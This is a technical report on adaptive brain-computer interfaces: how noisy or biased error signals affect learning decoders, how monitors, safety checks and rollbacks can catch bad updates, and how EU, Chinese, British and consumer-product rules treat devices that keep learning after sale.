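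Error signals are difficult to detect in a single attempt. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, devices learned from error signals recorded by scalp electrodes. The detector was right 73.8%, 72.5% and 74.3% of the time in the three experiments, so it misclassified about one reaction in four.

A learner can cope with this if the misreadings are random. Suppose an action is right with probability $q$, and the detector is wrong with probability $k$ whatever the action. The chance that the device receives approval is

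$$q(1-k) + (1-q)k = k + (1-2k)q$$

If $k$ is below 0.5, better actions still receive more approval. With $k = 0.26$, the difference in approval between a good action and a bad one is about half its true size, which slows learning but doesn't misdirect it. With $k = 0.5$, every action receives the same approval, so the device can't learn from it which actions are better.

In *Unsupervised adaptation of brain machine interface decoders*, Gürel and Mehring (2012) simulated a user steering a cursor. An error signal that was right 80% of the time eventually trained the decoder as well as a perfect one. At 60%, the decoder's median error was about 30% higher, and at 50% it rose drastically. Real detectors are right about 74% of the time, which is within the workable range.

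An error-signal detector can be biased. Suppose a robotic arm can move quickly or slowly, and its quick movements often startle the user. The detector may then mistake the startle response for an error signal.

| | Quick movement | Slow movement |
|---|---|---|
| Right action | 80% | 60% |
| Right actions that the detector reads as errors | 40% | 10% |
| Errors that the detector reads as right | 25% | 25% |
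| Approval that the device receives | 53% | 64% |

The device will learn to move slowly, although slow movements are wrong twice as often as quick ones. More data won't help, because the device is correctly maximising a reward that favours the wrong action. If the detector had the same 25% error rate for every movement, quick or slow, right or wrong, it would approve 65% of quick movements and 55% of slow ones, and the device would learn to move quickly.

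Training can also bias the detector. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, a review, notes that errors are usually rarer than correct actions, so the detector has fewer examples of them to learn from, which skews its classifications. Collecting enough examples typically takes 20 to 30 minutes, so users need a calibration session again.

As the device makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of the error detector's alarms are false. If the device makes a mistake 5% of the time, and the detector correctly identifies 74% of mistakes and 74% of correct actions, only about 13% of its alarms are real. An algorithm that changed the decoder after every alarm would mostly be responding to mistakes the device hadn't made.

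*Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials* describes a system that eight people controlled while it was still learning to interpret their error signals. In 500 steps, they reached an average of 6.88 correct targets and 1.50 wrong ones. That many wrong targets might be acceptable for a cursor, but not for a wheelchair near a staircase.

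### Whether a wrong signal always does harm

Sousa and Tinkhauser accept that some people may benefit from adaptive stimulation even if the stimulator is following an artefact from the heart. This is plausible because heart activity and beta power have similar daily rhythms, so a stimulator following either one would tend to lower the current at night and raise it during the day.

A steady artefact may make no difference. If heartbeats add 100 units to every reading, a clinician who sets the thresholds from those readings will set them 100 units higher, and the current will change at the same moments as it would without the artefact. Brief artefacts may also do little harm if the patient is comfortable at both stimulation limits. *Adaptive DBS at Match Point* calls for this kind of error tolerance.

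But Sousa and Tinkhauser say only that heart-guided stimulation might help, and they report no evidence that the man in Bern was better off. Heartbeat is also a poor guide to when medication is wearing off, which dual-threshold stimulation is meant to track. If the patient gains only a reduction in current at night, a timer could provide that more reliably.

The argument is weaker still for a device that learns. If a device follows a fixed rule, a clinician can find an artefact, judge that it does little harm and expect the device to keep treating it the same way. An algorithm that chose its own feedback signal might rely more and more on the heartbeat, because the heartbeat is strong, regular and easy to predict. The arms-up test takes only a moment, but someone would have to repeat it as the algorithm changed.

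## Whether monitoring and fail-safes can catch a bad update in time

Clinicians can't repeat a test like raising both arms every time an algorithm updates itself, so software would have to do most of the checking. It could stop a bad update before the device starts using it, or catch it afterwards while the user is relying on the device. Existing methods should catch a large, sudden failure fairly quickly. Small or gradual failures are much harder to catch, partly because detecting them takes a lot of data and partly because adaptation can hide them.

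### One update, step by step

If a decoder had collected a morning of new data, a cautious device would take the resulting update through eight steps. Researchers have tried most of these steps in people, but not all of them together.

| Step | What the device does | Evidence in people |
|---|---|---|
| Check the signal | Discards recordings with faults or artefacts | Card and colleagues did this when they retrained T15's speech decoder from scratch |
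| Train a copy | Fits new weights while the old decoder stays in use | In T15's home system |
| Test the copy | Scores it on data it did not train on, both new and old | In T15's home system, on new sentences |
| Compare with a frozen decoder | Checks that updating beats doing nothing | Fan and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues did this with T5 |
| Limit the change | Rejects weights that have moved too far | A fixed cap seems to be only a proposal; Madduri's volunteers used a softer version that blends old and new weights |
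| Release | Switches decoders when the user expects it | T15 ended each cursor calibration himself, once he was satisfied with the control |
| Watch | Looks for signs of failure during use | Pun and colleagues tested a monitor, but only on old recordings |
| Roll back | Restores an earlier decoder | Automatic rollback seems to be only a proposal |

In T15's home system, each new sentence had a 67% chance of going into the training data and otherwise went into a test set. The device trained on sentences from that day and three earlier days. It adopted a new version only if that version did better on the test set.

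This is a sensible safeguard, but the test was fairly weak. After 30 sentences, the test set would contain only about ten. The device could also train for up to 50 short rounds in a session, so an update had many chances to look better by luck.

The review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) points out that the test is also only as reliable as the user's confirmations. T15 told the researchers that he pressed the wrong rating button for less than 1% of sentences, but they couldn't check this. Confirmed sentences also leave out many of the decoder's worst mistakes, both in testing and in training.

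Comparing an updated decoder with a frozen one can show that updating did not help. Wilson and colleagues had participant T5 alternate between three cursor decoders within each session: one that learned from inferred targets, one that realigned its signals, and one with fixed weights. The realigning decoder often failed to beat the fixed one, for example on day 12.

The fixed decoder also recovered on its own. T5 took an average of 6.83 seconds to reach a target with it on day 14 but only 3.61 seconds on day 28, presumably because his brain activity had drifted back towards its earlier pattern. An old decoder that has stopped working may therefore be worth keeping.

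*When Should Deployed BCI Decoders Adapt?* (2026) tested a "gate" meant to let a decoder for scalp recordings adapt only when an update would help. When the researchers artificially mixed the channels together, adapting restored much of the lost accuracy. Under natural drift between sessions in nine people, the gate never allowed adaptation, and the frozen decoder still averaged 73.5% and 76.1% accuracy in the two tests. Adapting would have helped some of these people, but the gate failed to detect which ones. A monitor that performs well on simulated faults may therefore do much worse on real drift.

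### How many mistakes it takes to notice a problem

After release, the simplest check is to count mistakes. Suppose the user confirms or rejects 100 selections and the decoder's true accuracy is 90%. The standard error, which measures how much the score varies by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{100}} = 0.03$$

or 3 percentage points. A decoder that is working normally will often score 87% or 93%, so the alarm has to allow for this. Suppose it goes off at 83 correct selections or fewer.

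| True accuracy after the update | Chance that the alarm goes off |
|---|---|
| 90% (no change) | 2% |
| 85% | 33% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 70% | Over 99% |

The alarm would almost certainly catch a disastrous update, but it would miss a five-point drop two times out of three. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 900 selections. A cursor user might make that many in an afternoon, but T15 produced only about 400 sentences on a typical day of use, so a speech device could take days to detect a small decline.

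Checking more often gives earlier warnings but more false ones. A device that runs a check every hour, with a 1% false-alarm rate, will raise

$$24 \times 365 \times 0.01 \approx 88$$

false alarms a year. If it also has four real failures a year and catches them all, 96% of its alarms will be false, and many users would probably start ignoring them. The device could wait for two alarms in a row, which would cut the false alarms to about one a year if they were independent. They probably aren't, because a user who is tired at three o'clock is likely to be tired at four. Waiting also leaves the user with a bad decoder for another hour.

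### Monitors that need no labels

Counting mistakes requires someone to identify them. Pun and colleagues developed a monitor, MINDFUL, that avoids this by using only the recorded brain activity and the decoder's output. It compares the latest minute of use with a reference period when the decoder worked well.

They tested it on recordings from T11 and T5, whose cursor decoders had fixed weights and eventually got much worse. The method has four steps:

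1. Choose reference moments from the first session or two, when the cursor was heading within 4 degrees of the target.
2. Reduce each moment to nine numbers. Five summarise the main patterns of brain activity, and the other four are the decoder's estimates of horizontal and vertical speed, now and 20 milliseconds earlier.
3. Calculate the average of each number over the latest 60 seconds, and how the numbers vary together.
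4. Measure how far these statistics are from those of the reference period.

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two distributions. With one number instead of nine, it is

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_2^2} + \frac{(\mu_2-\mu_1)^2}{\sigma_2^2} - 1 + \ln\frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2}\right)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1^2$ are the average and variance in the reference period, and $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are those of the latest minute. If nothing has changed, $d = 0$. If the average moves by one standard deviation, $d = 0.5$. If the average stays the same but the variance quadruples, $d \approx 0.32$.

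The table gives the correlation between the score and the cursor's angle error, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| What the score uses | T11 (142 days) | T5 (28 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity only | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Decoder output only | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.72 |

The combined score therefore accounts for about 86% of the variation in T11's cursor error and 52% of T5's. For T11, it also worked with a reference period of about 16 minutes of ordinary computer use, such as browsing the web, so setting up the monitor might not require prompted targets.

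These are good results for a method that works without data on what the user wants. But T11's correlation may overstate the monitor's usefulness, because T11's decoder failed abruptly between days 93 and 100. Any measure that separates the periods before and after the failure will correlate strongly with error, even if it can't detect the start of a decline.

The monitor can also miss a serious failure completely. Suppose a signal is +1 when the user intends to move right and −1 when they intend to move left, and they do each equally often. The signal's average is 0 and its variance is 1, and neither changes if the signal's meaning reverses. The score therefore stays at zero, although the cursor now goes the wrong way every time. In practice, the user would probably react in a way that changed the signal, and Pun and colleagues suspect that such reactions contributed to their scores.

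Their study points to several other limits:

- The score generally tracked performance less well when the reference moments came from movements in a single direction. Someone who spends an hour scrolling down a page could cause a similar imbalance.
- Faults such as lost wireless data made the score jump. Retraining would be the wrong response, because the relation between brain activity and intention hasn't changed.
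- T11's scores went up to about 2.75 and T5's only to about 0.9, so an alarm set for T11 might never go off for T5.
- The monitor did not track shifts in average firing rates, because the systems already corrected for them.

Pun and colleagues have not yet shown that the monitor works during live use or with a decoder that adapts.

Later work on muscle signals was discouraging. *Detecting Domain Shifts in Myoelectric Activations* (2025) tested established drift detectors without giving them labels. Most had false-positive rates above 90%, even with tuned sensitivity. Muscle activity changes whenever a person changes grip, which probably makes harmless changes hard to tell from harmful ones.

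### How adaptation can hide decay

A fixed decoder becomes less accurate as its signals get worse, which gives the user some warning. An adaptive decoder can compensate for each lost electrode by relying more on the others, so its accuracy may stay high for months, then fall suddenly when too few good electrodes remain.

He and colleagues therefore propose that long-term studies of speech interfaces report three results separately: signal stability (such as how many channels still work and how far their activity has drifted), the performance of a frozen decoder before any update, and performance after updating. Together, these results can help locate a problem.

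| Signals | Frozen decoder | Adaptive decoder | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Steady | There is little drift, and updates may be unnecessary |
| Steady | Worse | Steady | The user's brain activity has changed, and the updates are keeping up |
| Worse | Worse | Steady | The electrodes or tissue are deteriorating, and adaptation is hiding it |
| Steady | Steady | Worse | The updates are doing harm |

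If a study reported only the last decoder's accuracy, readers could not tell the first three situations apart. He and colleagues also want researchers to measure performance immediately before and after each update, and to record how much new data, calibration time and outside help the update required. Khajehnejad and colleagues similarly recommend reporting performance without recalibration.

Card and colleagues provide two of the three results for participant T15. After 19 months, more than 90% of the electrodes in each of his four arrays could still detect nearby neurons firing. His adaptive decoder also remained accurate, but their main results don't include a frozen decoder running alongside the adaptive one.

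Testing a frozen decoder can mean asking someone to use a bad device. Engineers could instead run it on the same brain signals without showing its output. This should work fairly well for speech, where the user's brain activity depends less on moment-to-moment feedback. With a cursor, the results could be misleading because the user is steering in response to the mistakes of the decoder in use. Wilson and colleagues dealt with this by also starting each day with a short recording block in which T5 attempted movements without controlling the cursor.

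### Stopping a bad command

A device can check each command before carrying it out, even if nobody has noticed a bad update. The simplest check is a confidence threshold. For example, T11's decoder clicked only when the estimated probability of a click was above 98%. T15 could adjust his click decoder's sensitivity on the screen.

A confidence threshold works only if the decoder's confidence matches its accuracy, and a bad update can make a decoder confidently wrong. Kim and Parker Jones (2025) report in *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* that one of their decoders for scalp recordings had an average confidence of 73% but was right only 30% of the time.

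The GUARDIAN system was designed for a robot that can grasp, release, move to an object or rotate. Three checks cover the signal: whether the decoder's uncertainty is too high, whether the recording contains too much artefact, and whether the chosen command keeps changing. Three more cover the command: whether the robot can reach the object, whether its position would be safe, and whether the action can follow the previous one. If any check fails, the robot stays idle.

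To measure uncertainty, GUARDIAN first tones down the decoder's probabilities $p_i$ for the four commands, then calculates their entropy:

$$\tilde{p}_i = \alpha p_i + \frac{1-\alpha}{4}, \qquad \hat{H} = -\frac{1}{\ln 4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\tilde{p}_i\ln\tilde{p}_i$$

The entropy $\hat{H}$ is 0 when one command is certain and 1 when all four are equally likely. The robot stays idle if the entropy exceeds the limit of 0.75. With $\alpha = 0.8$, a decoder that gives one command a 90% probability and splits the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.57, so the command passes. At 70%, the entropy is 0.79, which is over the limit.

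Kim and Parker Jones tested GUARDIAN on existing recordings from nine people imagining movements. They report a "safety rate" of 94–97%, which counts both wrong commands the monitor stopped and right commands it allowed. The last two rows of this table are calculated from their results.

| | Most accurate decoder | Least accurate decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Commands the decoder got right | 46% | 27% |
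| Commands GUARDIAN stopped | 52.3% | 71.2% |
| Safety rate | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| Safety rate of a monitor that stops everything | 54% | 73% |
| Share of the allowed commands that were wrong | 8% | 8% |

The least accurate decoder gets a higher safety rate because it produces more wrong commands to stop. A user would care more about the last row, since about one in twelve of the movements the robot made would be wrong. The robot would also ignore more than half of all commands.

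Even these figures are open to doubt. If they are right, GUARDIAN stopped 50 of every 54 wrong commands from the most accurate decoder and only 2 of every 46 right ones, which is remarkably good for signals this poor. A separate noise test in the same paper gives a safety rate of just 36.5% on clean recordings. With the settings reported for one decoder ($\alpha = 0.5$), even a completely certain prediction would have an entropy of 0.77 and fail the check, yet GUARDIAN allowed 32% of that decoder's commands.

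Checking the command separately from the brain signal is still a good idea, because a rule that an arm must not enter the space around someone's face doesn't depend on the decoder being right. The tests used only fixed decoders, and Kim and Parker Jones leave combining these checks with recalibration to future work.

Speech devices also need a way to prevent output when the user isn't trying to speak. *Don’t put words in my mouth* found that hearing speech can activate a decoder trained on speech production, because the brain area that many speech interfaces record from responds to both. A device could therefore start typing while its user is listening to someone else.

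He and colleagues suggest a separate muscle sensor as a start switch and a veto, which could still work if the decoder failed.

### What the device should fall back to

The safe response to an alarm depends on the device. Stopping is usually right for a robotic arm, but stopping a device that treats symptoms could bring them back, and stopping a speech device could leave its user unable to speak.

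| Device | Safe state | How it could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stimulator | Steady stimulation at a level the clinician has chosen | The level may be out of date |
| Cursor or speech decoder | An older decoder, with another way to communicate | The signals may have drifted since it last worked |
| Robotic arm | No movement | The arm may stop while holding a hot drink over the user's lap |

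If a stimulator held its current steady when the alarm went off, an artefact could leave the patient at the upper stimulation limit, so the stimulator should instead move gradually to the chosen level. A robotic arm may need a different response when it is holding something or touching someone.

An older decoder is a safe fallback only if it still works. T11's original decoder would have been a poor fallback after day 100. A device could refresh its fallback regularly, but if it did so after every update, it might replace the last good decoder with a bad one. A safer device would keep several decoders, such as yesterday's, last month's and the one from the clinic, and test them from time to time. If the fallback is also the frozen decoder in the tests that He and colleagues recommend, those tests could check it without the need for extra ones.

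Someone who depends on a speech decoder also needs a way to communicate without it. Before his implant, T15 could type about 6 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse, which is slow but enough to ask for help. A person may lose this ability too as ALS progresses, so someone has to check that the backup still works, as well as checking the implant.

### Following up after an alarm

An alarm doesn't show whether the cause is an update, a loose connector, an infection or a change in the user's health. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) reviews the clinical evidence and finds it too fragmented for easy comparisons between implants. The studies are small, some share participants, and long-term follow-up is incomplete.

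They also use different denominators. One serious failure in a single-participant study like T15's could count as a failure in 100% of participants or as one failure in 3,800 hours of use.

Tu proposes a common record that begins before surgery and continues until the person stops using the device. All studies would collect the same small set of data, with additions for each type of implant. A new problem would trigger extra follow-up, in which clinicians would confirm it, work out the cause, escalate it if necessary and record the outcome. Tu's safety outcomes include surgical complications, device faults and the loss of a function that a participant has come to depend on.

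The proposal covers the whole implant, but the same steps would suit a bad update. Suppose a speech decoder's accuracy falls. The user could confirm the problem by copying a short text from the screen, and engineers could then run the previous decoder on the recording from that test. If the previous decoder does well, the update is probably at fault. If it fails too, they should check the electrodes and the user's health. The record should include how long the user went without a working device.

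Tu says the approach needs prospective testing at several centres, independent review of incidents, and advice from participants and caregivers before it can inform formal guidance.

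## How rules in the European Union, China and the United Kingdom treat learning devices, and where wearables fall

A manufacturer that sells a learning device abroad can't rely on its FDA change control plan, because each market has its own rules on changing a device after approval. The European Union has the most detailed rules for AI that learns after sale, but their main duties don't apply to medical devices until August 2028. The British regulator supports approving changes in advance, but no law yet provides for it. China has approved an implant that restores hand movement, but no public information seems to show that the implant keeps learning. In all three places, a company whose decoder learns continuously from one person would have to argue its case under rules that regulators wrote mainly for other products.

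### How European device law treats a change

In the EU, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses riskier medical devices before they go on sale. Implanted brain-computer interfaces are in the highest risk class. After approval, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about any change that may affect the device's safety or performance. According to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, the notified body then either reviews that change alone and adds to the certificate, or requires a full new assessment. Read literally, the duty to report changes covers every nightly refit, because refits are meant to change performance.

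Device law also requires software to be repeatable. If that means the same signal must always produce the same output, no learning decoder can comply, as Hogan Lovells point out. A narrower reading would require only that each version of the decoder always give the same output for the same signal. A learning device could meet that standard if it stored every version. Engineers investigating an accident could then replay the recorded signals through the version in use that day.

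In 2023, the association of German notified bodies held that AI which keeps learning in the field was in principle not certifiable, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported. The position had softened a little by the time the German and European associations published a joint questionnaire for manufacturers, Team-NB and IG-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024). According to ECA Academy's summary, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*, the associations consider self-learning systems difficult to certify without suitable tests of the product's safety.

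Assessment is difficult partly because there may be no single new version to assess. RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device*, a textbook chapter for regulatory specialists, describes devices that all run copies of one model. The manufacturer can retrain and validate that model before sending it to every device. When decoders learn from their own users, each one changes separately, so a thousand users would soon have a thousand different decoders. A notified body could realistically examine only the procedure that produces them.

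### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, deals with learning more directly. According to joint guidance from the EU's coordination group of national device regulators and its AI board (MDCG, 2025), AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as "high-risk" if a notified body has to assess it. That would include the decoder in any implanted interface on sale in the EU, but not a device that a hospital builds for its own patients under the in-house exemption, or one that is still in clinical trials.

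Of the provisions in these laws, Article 15 of the Act comes closest to addressing closed loops. If a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, its manufacturer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of what the Act calls "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The manufacturer must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

The duty clearly fits a speech decoder that trains on its own mistaken output "Mary". It fits less well when a person and a decoder destabilise each other, because the outputs can stay accurate until the overcorrections begin. A manufacturer could check every training label and still miss this problem.

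Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. The MDCG adds that the system should have built-in constraints that the system itself can't override. A clinician's limits on stimulation are one example. The MDCG also notes that human intervention can be dangerous, and warns against allowing it at critical moments in highly autonomous surgery. The same caution applies to switching off a stimulator.

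The Act also gives some responsibility for oversight to "deployers", the people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. The term excludes personal, non-professional use, so a hospital could be a deployer, but someone who uses a speech decoder at home to talk to their family would not be. Most of the oversight for home use therefore has to come from how the manufacturer designs the device.

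Article 43 is the EU's nearest equivalent to a change control plan. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If the system keeps learning after sale, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. The nightly refit of the hypothetical spelling device looks like the kind of change this article was meant to cover.

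Device law has no matching exemption. The joint guidance recommends reading device law as if it did, so that a change exempt under the AI Act doesn't need a new review under device law either, but the guidance isn't binding. Hogan Lovells note that notified bodies tend to be strict, partly because decisions of the EU's Court of Justice have increased their risk of liability. A notified body that relied on the guidance to skip a review might later have to defend that choice in court. *MDCG 2025-6*, an explanation of the guidance by the consultancy OpenRegulatory, advises manufacturers to assess each change separately under the two laws.

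Manufacturers also lack EU guidance on what a plan for future changes must contain. EU regulators expect to base this guidance on work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which tries to align national rules. The law firm Hogan Lovells thinks the exemption will probably cover only gradual changes that leave the device's function and intended use much the same. This description would fit a decoder that adjusts to drifting signals, but not a cursor decoder that also learned to steer a wheelchair.

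### When the European duties begin

In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices, including those in Articles 14 and 15, until 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. They did not postpone Article 43, but it has little effect until there are high-risk duties to assess.

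Devices already on sale by that date get more time. The high-risk duties apply to them only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and what counts is when the first unit of a model went on sale. Suppose a company launches a learning speech implant in July 2028. It could sell the same model in 2031 without meeting the duty on feedback loops, while a competitor that launched in September 2028 would have to meet it from the start. (Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, which might include some devices made for public hospitals.)

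It is unclear whether a decoder that rewrites its own weights is changing its "design". The company could argue that the design is the learning procedure, which stays the same even as the weights change. If regulators accept this, a device that learns from the day it goes on sale could stay outside the duty on feedback loops for years. A company that sold a fixed decoder and later switched on continuous learning would have a much weaker argument.

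The duties may change before 2028. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where manufacturers can skip parts of the AI Act because device law already gives equal protection. Articles 14 and 15 are among the provisions it may limit. Limiting them for feedback loops would be hard to justify, though, because the MDCG acknowledges that device law doesn't explicitly address risks specific to AI. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

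The July amendments do at least include a provision for devices that learn. Notified bodies must state which types of AI they are competent to assess, and the new list of types has a separate code for systems that "learn from their environment". A manufacturer may therefore need a notified body competent to assess both brain implants and learning algorithms, and few probably will be.

### China's first approved movement implant

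On 13 March 2026, China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) approved NEO, an implant made by the Shanghai company Neuracle. NEO is meant to restore partial hand movement to people with spinal cord injuries in the neck (Conventus Law, *China Clears World's First Invasive Brain-Computer Interface For Commercial Use*). It works with an air-powered glove that helps the wearer grasp (Jin, 2026, *Chinese Startup Neuracle's BCI System Is First in World to Be Cleared*).

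The FDA approved Medtronic's adaptive stimulator a year before NEO was approved. The many reports that call NEO the world's first approved invasive brain-computer interface are therefore right only if the term excludes such stimulators.

The main evidence for NEO comes from 32 cases. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports that the university's Huashan Hospital was one of the trial's lead institutions and worked with 11 other medical institutions. Thirty-two cases is a large number for an implanted movement interface, but too few to rule out uncommon harms. If none of 32 people had a particular complication, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%, at the 95% confidence level. Experience from ordinary use is also limited so far. In March, Neuracle expected the first clinical use of the approved device later in the year, according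 to China Daily's *Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod* (2026).

Public accounts of the approval mostly describe what NEO does for patients, and there seems to be no public evidence that its decoder changes after approval. Neuracle may well fit the decoder to each user and recalibrate it from time to time, as other groups do. That would not make NEO a device that learns continuously, and its approval shouldn't count as a precedent for such devices.

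China's rules on algorithm updates would make continuous learning awkward. In guidelines from 2022, the NMPA's device evaluation centre classified updates by cause. If a manufacturer changes the algorithm's structure or retrains it on entirely new data, the update normally counts as major and needs approval. If the manufacturer only adds training data, the update is major when performance on the same test set differs significantly from performance at the last registration.

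This makes sense for software that reads scans, because an old scan remains a fair test. With a brain-computer interface, the old test set consists of old brain signals. A decoder that has adapted well to this month's signals may do worse on last year's, so the update would be classed as major because the adaptation worked. A decoder that retrained each night on only that day's data would have the same problem, because all its training data would be new each time.

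### The British position and its test programme

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices under rules from 2002. The agency supports change control plans, but those rules don't yet provide for them. It has agreed five guiding principles with the American and Canadian regulators and published them as *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*. According to NHS guidance, upcoming changes to the regulations should introduce the plans. In the meantime, the NHS's *Improving or updating medical devices after deployment* says developers must justify a change and may have to seek approvals again.

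The MHRA has been trying out possible rules in a programme called AI Airlock. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven technologies chosen from 51 applicants, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). The seven included tools for clinical note-taking, cancer diagnosis and detecting rare eye diseases. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* lists change control plans and monitoring after sale among the problems the pilot phase left unresolved.

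The part most relevant to learning devices was a workshop in February 2026, described in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*. Regulators, clinicians, companies and researchers tested a draft flowchart for deciding when a change is significant. They applied it to three products: a tool that summarises patient notes, one that helps triage suspected skin cancers, and one that analyses retinal scans. None of these learns from a single patient, and the report is not official policy, but several of its conclusions are relevant to devices that do.

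Participants worried that continuous training could keep producing "significant" changes. They also felt that a plan shouldn't include changes nobody can adequately monitor. If the MHRA adopted this condition, a speller would probably qualify for a plan more easily than a self-tuning stimulator, whose mistakes are harder to count.

Workshop participants strongly agreed that small changes can add up to a large one, and that a plan should specify when the total requires a new assessment. They didn't settle where to set that point. One possible answer is to cap the total movement of the decoder's weights from the clinic version, as the spelling device does, although weight changes are only a rough guide to how differently the device will behave.

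Participants also wanted plans to state when a device would return to an earlier version and how users would find out. They recognised that removing the AI may be unrealistic once a service depends on it. It may also be unrealistic for a person who has lost every other quick way of communicating.

The report also notes that change control plans generally aren't meant for responding to device failures. Suppose several electrodes stop working overnight and the user can't talk until the speech decoder is refitted. The company might consider this an ordinary refit under its plan, but a regulator might consider it a repair to a faulty implant. The company would do well to settle the question in advance, so that the user isn't left unable to talk while it is decided.

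EU decisions may also affect which devices can be sold in Britain. In February 2026, the MHRA opened a consultation on proposals to extend the transition period for devices that carry the EU's CE mark and to recognise the mark, according to *MHRA* (2026) by the law firm Hill Dickinson. If they are adopted, a manufacturer whose learning decoder has been accepted by a European notified body might need little further approval to sell it in Britain.

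### When a headband or wristband is a medical device

The same wearable can fall under strict or light rules, depending mainly on what its manufacturer says it is for. Under European law, a product's intended purpose is the one given in its label, instructions and advertising. Medical purposes include diagnosing or treating a disease and compensating for an injury or disability. A wristband that turns muscle signals into clicks is a consumer gadget if the company sells it for playing games, but it is probably a medical device if the company advertises it as a way for people with paralysis to use a computer. American law works similarly.

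IpsiHand, made by the American company Neurolutions, is a medical product whose headset reads brain signals from the scalp and moves a brace on the wearer's hand. The FDA authorised it in 2021 for stroke rehabilitation, so the company needs to consider whether a significant change to the device's algorithm requires a new application.

Meta's Neural Band is a consumer wristband that reads muscle signals, which its decoder turns from small finger movements into commands for a pair of display glasses. Meta sells it as a controller, not a treatment, so it can update the decoder without asking a medical regulator. This is reasonable while the worst likely error is opening the wrong message. If a wearer with weak hands came to depend on the band to call for help, a bad update could do them real harm, but their reliance wouldn't by itself change Meta's intended use.

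Some headbands fall between these two cases because they make health-related claims without mentioning a disease. The FDA generally leaves low-risk products alone if they promote only general wellness, such as relaxation or better sleep. In Britain, the MHRA has published guidance on how to tell regulated mental-health apps from wellness tools. Hill Dickinson describes this guidance.

The rules are stricter for wearables that stimulate the brain. EU device law covers equipment that sends currents or magnetic fields through the skull to change brain activity, even if it has no medical purpose. The MDCG confirms that AI in such products can be high-risk too. The FDA likewise gives a neurostimulation product sold to improve memory as an example of one that isn't low-risk. In the EU, a headband that only reads brain signals can therefore fall outside device law, but one that also adjusts stimulation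 in response to them can't.

### Duties that remain for consumer products

The AI Act's duty on feedback loops normally doesn't apply to consumer wearables. The July 2026 amendments clarify that AI intended only for convenience or user assistance doesn't have a safety function, and a decoder that controls a menu seems to fit that description.

The Act treats "emotion recognition" as high-risk and defines it as inferring a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Taken literally, this could include any decoder that works out which way someone intends to move a cursor. Legislators probably didn't intend that, since the examples in the Act's preamble are all feelings, such as anger and amusement. A headband that claimed to detect its wearer's mood would fit the definition much more clearly, and the high-risk duties would apply to it from December 2027.

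General consumer law still applies. Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, companies may sell only safe products and must report serious accidents. Safety assessments can include how a product learns and evolves. A new EU liability law covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. When courts decide whether such a product was defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale.

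British companies have a similar general duty to sell only safe products. In the United States, a company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours. These duties mostly apply once something has gone wrong or a company has reason to expect that it will, and no outside body checks a consumer decoder's updates beforehand.

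| | Trigger for a new review | Advance approval of changes | Duties after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical devices | A change that may affect safety or performance; under the AI Act, also a "substantial modification" | The AI Act exempts changes determined in advance; device law has no matching exemption | Monitor the device and report serious incidents; for high-risk AI, also monitor how it performs as it learns |
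| Chinese medical devices | A major algorithm update, including a significant change in test performance | No clearly established route for continuous learning | Monitor and report adverse events |
| British medical devices | A significant change, which the MHRA has yet to define for AI | The MHRA supports it, but it is not yet in the regulations | Follow a formal monitoring plan, report incidents and correct faults |
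| Consumer wearables in the EU, Britain and the US | No routine review; a new medical purpose can bring the product under device law | Not required | Report serious hazards and deal with unsafe products |

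## What users and clinicians can see, refuse and reverse

The user is usually the first person to deal with a bad update, and the user's clinician is often the next. Neither is in a good position to oversee a device that learns. The user knows best how well the device works but is changing along with it, and someone who speaks through a decoder may have to use that decoder to report that it is faulty. A clinician can be more objective but may see the patient only every few months.

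### Why a user may miss a slow decline

People judge a device by what they are used to, and that changes as the device does. Suppose a user's idea of normal accuracy moves 5% of the way each day towards the accuracy the device actually delivers. If accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points a day, the gap between what the user expects and what they get levels off at

$$\frac{0.1}{0.05} = 2 \text{ points}$$

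In this illustrative example, accuracy falls by 9 points over 90 days, but the device never seems to the user more than 2 points worse than normal. The user would probably notice the same fall if it happened overnight. Asking "Has it got worse lately?" is therefore probably a poor test. It would be better to have the user copy the same short text every month and compare the score with the one from the clinic.

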